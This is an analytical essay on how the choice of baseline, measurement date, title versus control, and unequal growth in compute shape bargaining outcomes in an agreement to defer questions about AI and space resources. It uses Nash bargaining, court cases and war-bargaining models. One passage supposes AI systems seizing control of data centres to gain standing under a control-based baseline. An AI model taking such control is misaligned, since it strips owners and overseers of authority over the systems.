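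Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had to make that choice when it built the *Moral Parliament Tool*, software for dividing a charitable budget. Users set their confidence in different worldviews, and delegates for each worldview then vote or bargain over the money. If the delegates reach no bargain, the tool splits the budget in proportion to the user's confidence in each worldview and spends each share on whatever that worldview ranks highest. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, likewise starts by giving each theory its own share of a person's resources. Both are allotment baselines, with shares based on confidence in a theory instead of a head count.

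Rethink Priorities found that bargains happen "somewhat rarely" from this starting point. Suppose two worldviews have $100 each and different favourite projects. If they pool their money on a project that both rank second, each gets $200 spent on something it values less. Both benefit only if each considers the second choice more than half as good as its favourite. Worldviews that care mainly about animals, people alive today or the distant future seldom share such a project.

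Agreement is easier when the parties would otherwise use their resources against each other. Rethink Priorities gives the example of one donor who supports gun rights and another who supports gun control. Their donations would cancel out, so both do better by giving to Oxfam, even if neither thinks very highly of it. Similarly, if the two states received equal allotments of compute and would use them to build weapons aimed at each other, both would have a lot to gain from a settlement. They may prefer to keep their allotments and never settle if they would use them on separate projects at home.

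In August 2025, Tyler John's *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* proposed aligning AGI to a process that responds to every person's values in full. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, John named Nash bargaining as an attractive way to do this. One of the people behind Rethink Priorities' moral parliament project replied that, in their experience, the results of Nash bargaining were "very sensitive to your choice of defaults", and that true bargains could be quite rare with plausible defaults.

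The commenter added that anyone who is happy with the default gets disproportionate bargaining power. If the default is no future at all, it is hard to bargain with anti-natalists, who object to bringing new people into existence. If the default is more of the same, people who like the world as it is get that power. So a party can have a strong position without owning much. If the poor state in the example wanted humanity to leave space alone, it would get its wish for as long as the deferral lasted, and the others would have to offer it a lot to get it to settle.

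The commenter gave a numerical example with two worldviews. The first cares about suffering everywhere, in proportion to its amount. The second cares mostly about its own surroundings. Compared with the status quo, option A is worth 2 to the first worldview and 10 to the second, while option B is worth 4 and 6. Nash's rule picks the option with the larger product:

| Gains measured from | Option A | Option B | Preferred |
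|---|---|---|---|
| The status quo | 2 × 10 = 20 | 4 × 6 = 24 | B |
| The worst possible outcome | 10,002 × 12 = 120,024 | 10,004 × 8 = 80,032 | A |

The options are the same in both rows, but the disagreement point moves from the status quo to the worst outcome. This adds 10,000 units to the first worldview's gains and 2 units to the second's, because the worst outcome is that far below the status quo for each. Changing the zero of somebody's utility scale would not move the disagreement point.

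The preference reverses because the rule multiplies the worldviews' gains, so proportional changes determine which option it prefers. When gains are measured from the status quo, moving from A to B doubles the first worldview's gain and cuts the second's by 40%. When they are measured from the worst outcome, the same move raises the first worldview's gain by 0.02% and cuts the second's by a third. The worldview that most wants to prevent suffering loses nearly all its influence because the rule treats the absence of a catastrophe as a huge gain that this worldview has already received.

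The enormous number makes the effect vivid but isn't necessary. With the second worldview's baseline still 2 units below the status quo, the options tie if the first worldview's baseline is also 2 units below it, since 4 × 12 and 6 × 8 both equal 48. If the first worldview's baseline is any lower, option A wins.

Another commenter, MinusGix, doubted that defaults would matter much and suggested work on bargaining in which the parties can transfer utility to each other. But transfers alone don't remove the problem. The four parties above could divide the benefits however they liked, and the baseline still changed what each received.

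John agreed that defaults are a problem, especially in large decisions involving many people, and admitted to not having thought much about the matter. John most valued the extra weight that Nash's rule gives to people whose preferences are less satisfied, which would remain under a different baseline. But John also accepted that without the requirement that nobody end up below the disagreement point, it would no longer be rational for everyone to take part.

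In the four-party example, if frozen rules are actually in force but an arbitrator counts gains from zero, each party gets 100. The rich state would have had 120 without an agreement and the company 165, so they lose 20 and 65 by signing. Whether or not they deserve those amounts, the arbitrator would need some way to make them accept the decision.

### Dates, legal title and actual control

Even if the parties agree to freeze amounts, they still have to choose the date on which amounts are measured. Suppose the company held only 20 units when governments first proposed a deferral, and hurried to build another 20 before the deferral took effect. If the freeze covers what everyone held on the day it took effect, the company gets 115 in the settlement, as in the table. If it covers what they held on the day of the proposal, and the newer machines stay off, the company gets 100 and each of the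 others gets 5 more. Choosing a future date encourages everyone to build before it arrives.

The parties also have to decide whether holding something means controlling it or having legal title to it. Suppose the poor state bought 15 of the 50 units in the rich state's data centres, and the rich state has since cut off its access. The rich state holds 50 units and the poor state 10 if control counts, but 35 and 25 if legal title does. Using title instead of control shifts 15 units of the final settlement from the rich state to the poor one if amounts are frozen, and 45 if shares are frozen, because the total triples before they negotiate.

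American courts face both problems when a party asks for a preliminary injunction, an order controlling what the parties may do until a trial decides who is right. Such orders traditionally preserve the status quo, and a common definition of the status quo is the last uncontested status before the controversy. The court in *American Can Co. v. Local Union 7420, United Steelworkers of America* accepted this definition in a dispute over a work stoppage. According to a summary on the case-law site Go Syfert, a federal appeals court used the same definition in a case about an exclusive licence, and reversed a judge's order partly because it had changed the status quo.

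A 1991 dispute over credit cards centered on the choice between title and control. Sears, the retailer behind the Discover card, wanted to issue Visa cards, but Visa refused to admit it. A Sears subsidiary then bought from a federal agency a failed Utah savings institution, MountainWest, that was already a Visa member. MountainWest had issued about 5,800 Visa cards before the sale, and under its new owner it ordered 1.5 million. Visa discovered who owned it and blocked the order, and MountainWest asked a court to make Visa approve the cards before the trial.

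In *SCFC ILC Inc. v. Visa U.S.A. Inc.*, the trial judge, Sam (1991), called the status quo "the heart of this dispute". Federal law allowed the agency to transfer a failed institution's assets without anyone's approval, and Sam concluded that those assets included the Visa membership, which made MountainWest a member. Because members could launch large card programmes, Sam reasoned that letting MountainWest launch one would preserve the status quo, and granted the injunction.

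The appeals court reversed the decision. Ebel (1991), in *SCFC ILC, Inc. v. Visa USA, Inc.*, held that the status quo is the actual relationship between the parties, whether or not it matches their legal rights. MountainWest didn't have the cards, and Visa was refusing to approve them. Because MountainWest was asking to change that situation, it had a much heavier burden of proof, which the appeals court found it had not met. Ebel also considered MountainWest's evidence of irreparable harm weak, so it might have lost under the ordinary test too, although Sam had applied that test and ruled in its favor.

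The case had three candidates for the status quo: the legal right to issue 1.5 million cards, a complete block on the new cards, and the small programme of 5,800 cards that MountainWest ran for local depositors before Sears bought it. Neither judge chose the third, which was arguably the last arrangement that nobody disputed.

A court that relies on legal rights to identify the status quo may have to decide the whole case first. Hecht, a Texas judge, describes a dispute in which the city of Arlington was sending water-treatment sludge through its sewers to a plant in Fort Worth. Fort Worth said that this became illegal when the agreement between the cities ended. The court of appeals accepted that a violation of the law cannot be the status quo, but the trial still had to decide whether there was a violation. The court took the status quo to be the position just before the alleged end of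 the agreement and lifted the ban on the discharges. An agreement to defer questions about the rights of AI systems would have the same difficulty if it froze everyone's rightful holdings, because one of the deferred questions is whether a company can rightfully own an AI system.

Courts also have to decide which date defines the status quo. In a case about vehicle tags and registrations issued by a Native American tribe, the trial court granted an injunction protecting tribal members from arrests and citations. It refused to suspend the injunction during an appeal because the members would immediately lose that protection. The defendants argued that the injunction itself had changed the status quo by leaving the tribe free to issue as many tags as it wished. The appeals court suspended the injunction and restored the position from before it was granted, as the Tenth Circuit (2001) recounts.

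If the four parties adopted the last uncontested status as their baseline, the poor state would recover its 15 units, since nobody had disputed its access before the rich state cut it off. The company's late building would probably not count. Under Ebel's definition, the rich state would keep control and the company would keep its new machines. Ebel's definition is easier to apply but rewards a party that acts before anyone can stop it. Using the last uncontested status gives parties a reason to start disputes early, before their rivals' gains count as uncontested. It is also unclear when the controversy over advanced AI began.

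American courts weigh the status quo, however they define it, alongside who is likely to win at trial, who would suffer irreparable harm, how the harms to the two sides compare and where the public interest lies. The Tenth Circuit (2004) reconsidered its heavier burden for injunctions that alter the status quo and kept it with one change. A federal court in New Mexico was still applying Ebel's definition in 2024, according to Go Syfert. A deferral agreement could similarly let parties apply to change the baseline, with a heavier burden for large changes.

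The Tenth Circuit also disfavours a preliminary injunction that gives a party everything it could win at trial. A similar rule for deferrals would count against letting the rich state claim distant resources "temporarily" if nobody could later make it return them.

An unfair baseline does less damage in a lawsuit than in a bargain. A judge eventually decides the case on its merits, and the interim arrangement shouldn't affect the decision. The judge can also compensate anyone who suffered unjustly in the meantime. Ebel pointed out that MountainWest could receive triple damages if it won, which made the delay less harmful. Parties who bargain have no such protection unless they arrange it in advance, so a party with a bad baseline loses during the wait and then accepts worse terms at the end.

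### Parties who hold nothing

The people without holdings did fairly well in some rows of the table because the example required their consent. Without that requirement, they would have no place in the bargain, and under frozen rules the other three would divide the whole surplus of 100. Even with a fallback of zero, the right to refuse is worth 25 units to them under frozen rules and 75 under frozen amounts. For people who own nothing, that right may matter more than any small holding they could realistically obtain.

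Future people can't refuse an offer, so a trustee would have to do it for them. The trustee would need to know what future people would get without an agreement, which is difficult because the agreement may affect which people are ever born. Giving a payoff of zero to someone who would otherwise not exist assumes that existing and not existing can be compared on one scale, and philosophers disagree about whether they can. Equal allotments per person are also a problem, because if the parties count everyone who might live over the next million years, people alive today receive almost nothing.

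AI systems are property under current law, so they count as the company's assets. If the parties freeze the rules while they consider what rights AI systems should have, the company keeps everything those systems produce in the meantime. Its interim payoff is higher because the freeze provisionally denies AI systems any right to their earnings. A baseline defined by actual control might treat AI systems differently, since they could be running the data centres from day to day. But it would also reward an AI system for taking control before the chosen date.

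Equal allotments per person would be easy to manipulate if AI systems counted as persons, because the company could make a million copies of one. The parties would have to fix the list of recipients by some date, or treat all copies of a system as one recipient. Measuring gains from the worst possible outcome could also work badly for AI systems that can suffer. As with the first worldview in the parliament example, merely sparing them the worst would count as an enormous concession.

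Someone also has to decide who counts as a party before any of these baselines can apply. When a reader asked whether deep democracy would include insects, John replied that any choice of members is a value judgement. The existing members would have to argue it out, and could then use their votes to give standing to others. Yudkowsky's plan for admitting chimpanzees to coherent extrapolated volition works much the same way. But the first members may have a reason to keep others out. If the people without holdings were admitted, each of the other three parties would lose about 8 units under frozen rules and 25 under frozen amounts.

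## Who holds compute, wealth and authority, and how holdings grow during deliberation

In the four-party example, the rich state starts with half of the world's compute. Actual holdings are more lopsided. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI. The figure for China includes chips made there.

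### What a freeze in late 2026 would preserve

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, equal to roughly 5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the standard unit. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and the computing time that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. China would therefore have a lot at stake in whether a freeze followed legal title or actual control.

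Some of the companies that build the most advanced AI models own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they used a little over a third of the 17.1 million H100 equivalents reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI thinks the leading developers may capture a much larger share within a few years.

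OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A freeze that covered only ownership would protect these companies better than the developers that rent from them. When a rental contract ran out during the deferral period, the owner could raise the price or rent to someone else. The developer's interim payoff would then fall, even though it had lost none of its own property.

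Even fewer people hold legal authority over the models. The executives of the company that develops a model normally decide how to train it, who may use it and when to switch it off, and they answer to a board. Users choose the model's tasks within limits that the company sets, and governments can restrict what the company builds or sells. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill writes that a project building superintelligence would most obviously give its governing board final authority, including over any change to the principles the AI follows. If the AI became powerful enough, the project could turn into something like a world government. So a freeze that merely left company law unchanged could give a few boards far more power than anyone intended.

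The World Inequality Lab estimates that the richest tenth of adults own about three quarters of the world's private wealth, and the poorest half own about 2%. The poorest half would therefore enter the deferral period with almost no wealth to fall back on.

The largest owners of compute are adding to it quickly. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, lists their planned capital spending for 2026, most of which goes into AI:

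| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

Oracle expects to spend another $90–95 billion in its 2027 fiscal year, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that the five companies spent $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in during their latest quarter, and that only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. The companies borrow some of this money, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that data centres can serve as collateral. A sudden freeze could leave a company with debts it had expected growth to repay, and some of its "frozen" holdings could then pass to its lenders.

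### Which holdings last

A chip bought today will probably have little value by the end of a twenty-year deferral. Large technology companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, and competition makes chips lose their relative value even sooner. The AI Index estimates that world AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that continued and the five American companies bought nothing more, their share would fall from 71% to about 22% after one year and 7% after two. They keep their position only by spending more and more. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year.

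Land ownership has no expiry date, and neither would a recognised claim to an asteroid or a star system, but patents expire after about twenty years. A trained model doesn't wear out, but it loses most of its commercial value once competitors have something better. Elected officials hold authority for limited terms, while a company's control over its models has no fixed term.

An owner can also turn a short-lived holding into a lasting one. A company that leads in chips for five years could spend the income on land, mines and launch sites, which it would still own after its chips became obsolete. An agreement that froze chip holdings but allowed land purchases would not prevent this.

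If the parties froze everyone's stock of chips for decades, they would have to allow replacements for worn-out chips. They would then depend on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which fabricates almost every leading AI chip, so Taiwan could gain a strong position in the talks without owning much compute. They would also have to decide whether a much faster chip could replace a worn-out one.

### The arithmetic of unequal growth

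Suppose party 1 holds 60 units of resources and party 2 holds 40. If both holdings grow at the same rate, party 1 will have 60% of the total however long the deliberation takes. If party 1's holdings grow at 30% a year and party 2's at 20%, the ratio of party 1's holdings to party 2's rises by about 8% every year (1.3/1.2 ≈ 1.08).

| Years | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|
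| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 827 | 248 | 77% |
| 20 | 11,403 | 1,534 | 88% |

Party 2's holdings keep growing and reach six times their original size after ten years. But Nash's rule compares the parties' fallbacks, and Party 2's position in that comparison is getting worse.

Given enough time, growth rates matter more than initial holdings. If the parties swapped initial holdings but kept their growth rates, party 1 would start with 40%, catch up with party 2 after about five years and have 60% after ten.

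Epoch's ownership figures show a similar trend. As the five American companies' share rose from 63% to 71%, the ratio of their holdings to everyone else's rose by about 23% a year. Ten more years at that rate would bring their share to 95%. The trend may not last, because some of their customers want their own chips. Anthropic, for example, was planning to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

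### What this does to the settlement

Suppose the parties negotiate after ten years, and an agreement would give them k times what they hold together. If both value resources linearly and party 1 has a share s of the interim holdings, splitting the surplus equally gives it this share of the settlement:

s/k + (1 − 1/k)/2

The first term is what party 1 already has, as a fraction of the enlarged total. The second is half of what the agreement adds. For s = 0.77 and k = 10, the result is about 53%.

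Linear utility might suit someone who wants as many happy beings as possible to exist. Most people would find that extra resources matter less as they get richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of a party's resources is worth the same to it. Nash's rule then chooses the share x for party 1 that maximises

ln(xk/s) × ln((1 − x)k/(1 − s))

With the same numbers, party 1 gets about 59%.

| Agreement multiplies holdings by | Party 1's share, linear utility | Party 1's share, logarithmic utility |
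|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.5% | 66% |
| 10 | 53% | 59% |
| 100 | 50.3% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 50.03% | 54% |

In the linear case, a settlement leaves the absolute gap between the parties unchanged. If they hold 77 and 23 units, the gap stays at 54, which matters less as the total grows.

With logarithmic utility, each party's gain depends on the ratio of its share to its fallback. If an agreement worth 1,000 units gave them 500 each, party 1 would have 6.5 times its fallback and party 2 almost 22 times. Party 2 would lose more by refusing, so its position is weaker. Moving 1% of the total from party 2 to party 1 would raise party 1's gain in utility by about 1.1% and reduce party 2's by only about 0.7%. Such transfers therefore increase the product of the gains until party 1 has about 59% of the total. A larger k still brings the shares closer together, but slowly, because each party's gain depends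 on the logarithm of k.

This weakens Drexler's argument that abundance makes distribution unimportant. His argument works best for parties who value resources linearly, and those parties care most about getting a larger share. Parties with logarithmic utility end up further from an equal split, though the difference matters less to them because they are already very rich.

The calculation also holds k fixed while party 1's share rises from 60% to 77%. If the resources at stake are limited, k falls as the parties' own holdings grow. Suppose an agreement would always be worth 10,000 units, and the parties value these linearly:

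| Years of deferral | Party 1's share of interim holdings | k | Party 1's share of the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100 | 50.1% |
| 10 | 77% | 9.3 | 53% |
| 15 | 83% | 2.7 | 62% |
| 18 | 86% | 1.3 | 78% |

Deferral looks almost harmless to party 2 for the first ten years, but that doesn't make waiting safe. Most of the damage comes in the last few years, when the parties' separate holdings approach the total an agreement could offer. The surplus is gone before the end of year 19, and party 1 then has no reason to agree to anything.

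### Concessions that change later bargaining power

These calculations leave out force. If a party's holdings also affect its chances in a war, each interim concession changes what each party would get if the next round of talks failed. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled this problem for two states bargaining over territory.

In each round, state 1 proposes a division of the territory, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps all the territory permanently, but both states suffer losses from fighting. State 1's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round, so the division in each round sets the disagreement point for the next.

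State 1 demands as much as it can without provoking a war. Let x be its old share of the territory, y the share it now demands, and p(x) its chance of winning with a share x. The discount factor is δ, and c is what fighting costs state 2. If state 2 values every unit of territory equally, state 1 chooses y so that

(1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c = (1 − y) + δ × [(1 − p(y))/(1 − δ) − c]

The left side is what state 2 expects from fighting now. The right side is what it expects from one round of peace on its remaining territory, followed by war in the next round at the new odds. State 2 is just willing to accept this demand because it would do no better by fighting, even though it knows that state 1 can't credibly promise to demand nothing more later.

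The outcome depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning. In Fearon's model, a state with share x of the territory wins with probability p(x) = (1 − b)/2 + bx, with p kept between 0 and 1. If b is below 1, which Fearon calls defence dominance, a small state can hold off a larger one. If b is above 1, which he calls offence dominance, a small advantage in territory greatly improves the odds of winning.

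To compare them, suppose state 1 starts with the 77% that party 1 had after ten years. The discount factor is 0.9, and in a war, state 2 loses the equivalent of half of what the whole territory yields in one round.

| b | State 2's chance of winning a war at the start | State 1's share of the territory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36.5% | Falls to 67% after 10 rounds and approaches 60% |
| 1 | 23% | Rises by half a percentage point per round, to 100% after 46 rounds |
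| 1.5 | 9.5% | Rises to 100% after 6 rounds |

When defence is easy, the stronger state gives territory back, even though it makes all the offers. State 2 holds only 23% of the territory but has a better than one in three chance of winning all of it in a war, so it would fight if state 1 offered nothing. Each concession improves state 2's prospects in a war, but it improves what state 2 gets from peace by more. The concessions therefore shrink towards zero, and state 1's share settles at 1/2 + c(1 − δ)/(1 − b). This is above one half because state 1 makes the offers.

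When offence is easy, each gain makes the next one easier. State 2 accepts its own elimination in small steps because it would lose more by resisting any single step than it would save. Who survives then depends on the starting position. With b = 1.5, if state 1 started with less than 40%, it would have to keep making concessions until it had almost nothing left.

Fearon shows that the pattern holds for any procedure that lets both states choose war in every round, even if state 1 doesn't make all the offers, as long as territory moves in only one direction and the starting position is suitable. When defence is easy, the division ends up roughly balanced unless it started out too extreme, whereas easy offence eliminates or nearly eliminates the weaker side if the initial division is unequal enough.

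War can break out if a small concession suddenly makes the side receiving it much stronger. Fearon's example is a state that gains a foothold on the far side of a river or mountain range. The other side may then be unwilling to accept even the smallest demand. With AI, permission to run a system that could automate weapons research might cause such a jump in strength.

A deferral would give a leading party many chances to ask for small concessions, such as one more data centre or a few more satellites. Whether these would add up to dominance depends on how easily AI turns resources into military strength, which is hard to judge in advance. Nuclear weapons have arguably made defence easier, since a country with a small economy can deter one with a much larger economy. Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, describes a November 2026 podcast episode on whether dominance in space could break nuclear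 deterrence. Avi Parrack, who studied the question at Forethought, expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A party could also become dominant without taking anything from anyone. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). An economy that can produce AI workers and robots can use its output to make more labour, which makes more output, so the economy might grow faster as it gets larger. Davidson calls this superexponential growth, though he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

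In Davidson's illustration, an economy of initial size Y grows to Y/(1 − aYt) after t years. If a = 0.005, parties with 60 and 40 units start out growing at 30% and 20% a year, and their growth rates increase with their size. The larger party's share of the total rises from 60% to 69% after two years and 86% after three. At constant growth rates, reaching 86% would take about 17 years. The formula gives the larger party infinite output after three years and four months, so it can only describe a temporary phase, but even a short phase could change the distribution of holdings.

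One objection Davidson considers is trade. Countries that trade freely grow as a bloc, so the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow the United States, which produces only about 25% of world output, far less than its share of AI compute. A country would therefore need to pass 50% of world output first. Davidson thinks this is plausible for whoever leads in AI, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

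No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive at first. But a country with more than half of world output might accept a temporary loss in return for permanent dominance. It could also use the option of cutting off trade to negotiate a deal that preserved its lead.

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader's technology. Inventing a technology is harder than imitating it, and preventing imitation would require a large, coordinated effort by the leader's government. Companies in the leading country would want to sell their AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and much of the new machinery would then be built there. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely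 route is for a group of allies to extend today's export controls on chips.

A deferral agreement that froze the rules would leave those controls in place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 without access to foreign memory chips. China would therefore have good reason to insist that the agreement either freeze each country's share of compute or end the controls.

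Davidson thinks it's unlikely, but possible, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. If it had $1 trillion of physical capital that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. The four companies in Fitzgerald's table plan to spend almost three quarters of that initial $1 trillion in 2026 alone. Doubling every month is much harder. Davidson estimated that each doubling would take about a year just after AGI, though he later came to think faster growth more plausible.

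In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models when an early lead fades and when it compounds. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology, use of AI and hardware. Wider use of AI improves the technology and brings in money for more hardware. If these effects are strong enough, a modest lead grows into extreme dominance, even without AI improving itself, but strong enough copying lets the follower catch up. Sytsma ran the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions and found both outcomes.

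Sytsma also finds that a follower gets much more from acting while the gap is small. This gives parties to a deferral a reason to agree before deliberation starts on how their holdings can grow, while the weaker parties still have some bargaining power. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it, so it is more useful for identifying which mechanisms matter than for estimating how likely dominance is.

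### First claims in space

Copying helps followers catch up only while they still have resources to build with. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have vastly more energy than anyone who stayed on Earth. MacAskill worries about a "seizers keepers" rule, under which the first country or company to reach these resources keeps them.

Davidson explains how such claims could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country has 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. Eventually it would run out of things to invent, and other countries would catch up. But if countries had already claimed the solar system's resources in proportion to their output, the leader would still have 90% of them. This could happen even in a fair race if the resources were divided when the leader was furthest ahead.

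The leader's advantage in the race might also be larger than its economic size alone would give it. According to the Forethought podcast notes, SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The notes also mention several first-mover advantages in space, including claiming scarce orbital slots and building with material already there instead of launching it from Earth. Davidson doesn't settle whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

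Early claims strongly affect a settlement because they move resources from the surplus into the parties' fallbacks. For example, two parties who value resources linearly hold 77 and 23 units, and another 900 are unclaimed. If they settle before anyone claims more, party 1 gets 527 of the 1,000 units, or about 53%. If they first claim half of the 900 in proportion to what they hold, their fallbacks rise to 423.5 and 126.5, and party 1 gets 65%. If party 1 claims all of that half, it gets 75%. A large surplus makes interim holdings seem unimportant, but it shrinks as the parties claim resources before settling.

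Current law gives weak protection against private extraction of space resources. MacAskill describes the American position as very permissive, and says it's unclear which private uses would violate the Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on the subject. He also expects only a few years to pass between people realising that large-scale space settlement is coming and the settlement itself.

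### Would deliberation have to stop growth?

If unequal growth tilts the settlement, one remedy is to stop growth until the parties have decided. In *Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 paper defending markets and democracy as the way to govern the far future, Goldstein and Salib argue that this would be illiberal. At 3% annual growth, output would be about 370 times larger after 200 years. They argue that growth on that scale would transform society long before a 200-year reflection could finish preparing for the change, so the reflection would have to block even modest growth. They wonder whether it would also need bans on AI development and space settlement. If it needs no such bans, they ask how it differs from the debate that liberal societies have been having for centuries.

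The objection is strong against a total freeze lasting centuries, because billions of people would stay poor during the deliberation. But growth tilts the settlement only when the parties' rates differ, so 3% growth for everyone would not tilt it. If party 1 grew at 3% and party 2 at 2%, party 1 would have 62% after ten years and 91% after 200. A long deliberation at ordinary growth rates can therefore tilt the settlement as much as a twenty-year one at 30% and 20%. The parties could deal with this by keeping growth in proportion, without stopping it.

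A freeze could also cover only some kinds of growth. MacAskill suggests restrictions on claiming space resources, which might begin only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. He also suggests agreements to cap the number of chips or power stations built each year. Leaving space unclaimed would lower the ceiling on industrial growth by a factor of about a billion, but people on Earth could still become many times richer.

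A selective freeze makes most sense for holdings that will still count when the parties negotiate. More hospitals or better food would improve people's lives during the deferral period without giving anyone a permanent claim, but a star system would still belong to its first claimant a thousand years later. Preventing such claims also takes nothing from anyone, since nobody owns the stars yet. Goldstein and Salib would object, because they want to hand out space as ordinary property, possibly to whoever gets there first, and expect trade to correct the initial distribution. They also note that some distant resources move out of reach with every year of delay.

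Limits on chips would be harder to design. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65%, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A cap on the number of chips would have missed part of this growth. A cap on computing power would also leave gaps, since the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times over the past year while its raw computing power grew only 2.6 times. MacAskill accepts that software progress would be hard to slow by law and thinks physical construction is easier to monitor. Smuggling limits even this kind of monitoring. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

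The other way to avoid a long freeze is to think faster. Goldstein and Salib consider handing the reflection to a superintelligent AI that could do millions of years of human thinking in an hour. If the parties' holdings grow at 30% and 20% a year, their shares would not change noticeably in an hour, and even a year would only move party 1 from 60% to 62%.

Goldstein and Salib then ask what would happen if the AI reached conclusions that most people rejected. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal. If the AI had to persuade them, it might fail, and even if it succeeded, the discussion would move at human speed. Decades of argument could then follow the hour of reflection, and growth would continue during them. Fast reflection shortens the deferral period only if people can also check and accept its results quickly.

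The same AI might also make the economy grow faster. In Davidson's illustration, party 1 goes from 60% to 86% in three years, so a three-year deliberation would be too slow. Someone would also have to supply the computing power for the reflection, and today that would mean renting it from companies with a large stake in the answer.

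## Who gains from delay

A party gains from delay if it already receives more than it would under any settlement the others would accept. In the running two-party example, where the total is 100 and the interim payoffs are (50, 10), neither party is in this position. Party 2 would accept anything above 10, so many possible settlements would give party 1 more than 50. But if the interim payoffs were (85, 15), they would already add up to the full 100, and any change would leave at least one party worse off. Party 1 would then have no reason to end the deliberation.

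Two states arguing over territory are often in this situation. Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, models states that benefit from the status quo while they exchange offers, and that can also try to impose a settlement by force. Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it expects more from force than from talks in which neither side could use force. Because both sides lose something by fighting, at most one can be dissatisfied. The satisfied side in effect makes a final offer, and the dissatisfied side accepts it or fights. The offer is sometimes too low, because neither side knows how much the other minds the losses from fighting.

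In Powell's model, war is least likely when the status quo is close to the division that the states would expect from a war. An interim baseline can meet this condition at first and later fail to. Suppose the baseline gives party 1 60 and party 2 40, with no surplus, and advances in AI raise party 2's chance of winning a war from 40% to 70%. If the winner takes everything and party 2 loses the equivalent of 10 by fighting, whether or not it wins, party 2 expects 60 from a war and 40 from more deliberation. Further delay then benefits only party 1 and gives party 2 a reason to end the talks by force.

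Delay can also benefit a party that would gain from settling now, if it expects better terms later. Party 1 could settle today for 70 a year, or wait ten years and receive 50 a year in the meantime. At a discount rate of about 4%, those ten years make up about a third of the value of its whole future, so it would need about 80 a year afterwards to make the wait worthwhile. At a rate of 0.1%, it would need only 70.2. A party that cares more about the distant future therefore needs a smaller improvement in terms to justify waiting.

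If party 2 foresees this, it should offer better terms at once. Suppose both parties know that a settlement in ten years would be (85, 15). Waiting is then worth about 73 a year to party 1 and 13 to party 2, which leaves about 13 to gain from settling today. Splitting that gain equally gives (80, 20), so party 1 profits from the prospect of delay even if no delay takes place.

A deferral agreement may rule this out, because the parties have promised to deliberate before they settle. In this example, each party loses about 7 a year by keeping that promise. They might still accept the loss to avoid locking in a bad answer early, but a party with 80 can bear it much more easily than one with 20.

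### Stalling and sincere reflection

Some parties will ask for more time because they don't know the answer, and others will stall because delay benefits them. An AI company might request five more years to research whether its systems are conscious, either because it wants to know or because it wants five more years of their unpaid work. Even its executives may not be sure which motive is stronger.

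In Smith's model, where each side waits for the other to concede, a party can gain strength by refusing to bargain and leaving the other side to make all the offers. During a deferral, a party could do this without seeming unreasonable by saying it is still thinking.

Outsiders could judge a request for delay by how much the party making it receives while it waits. A request from a party that receives 10 a year is more convincing than one from a party that receives 50. This test can still mislead, because a state that wants space left alone benefits from delay whatever its income.

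The parties could also make delay expensive on purpose, for example by requiring any party that asks for an extension to give up part of its interim income. Economists have long treated costly delay as a source of information. In *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, Cramton and Tracy (1992) model a dispute in which only the firm knows how much its workforce is worth to it. A firm that can't afford a high wage proves this by enduring a dispute that a more profitable firm would end by agreeing to a higher wage.

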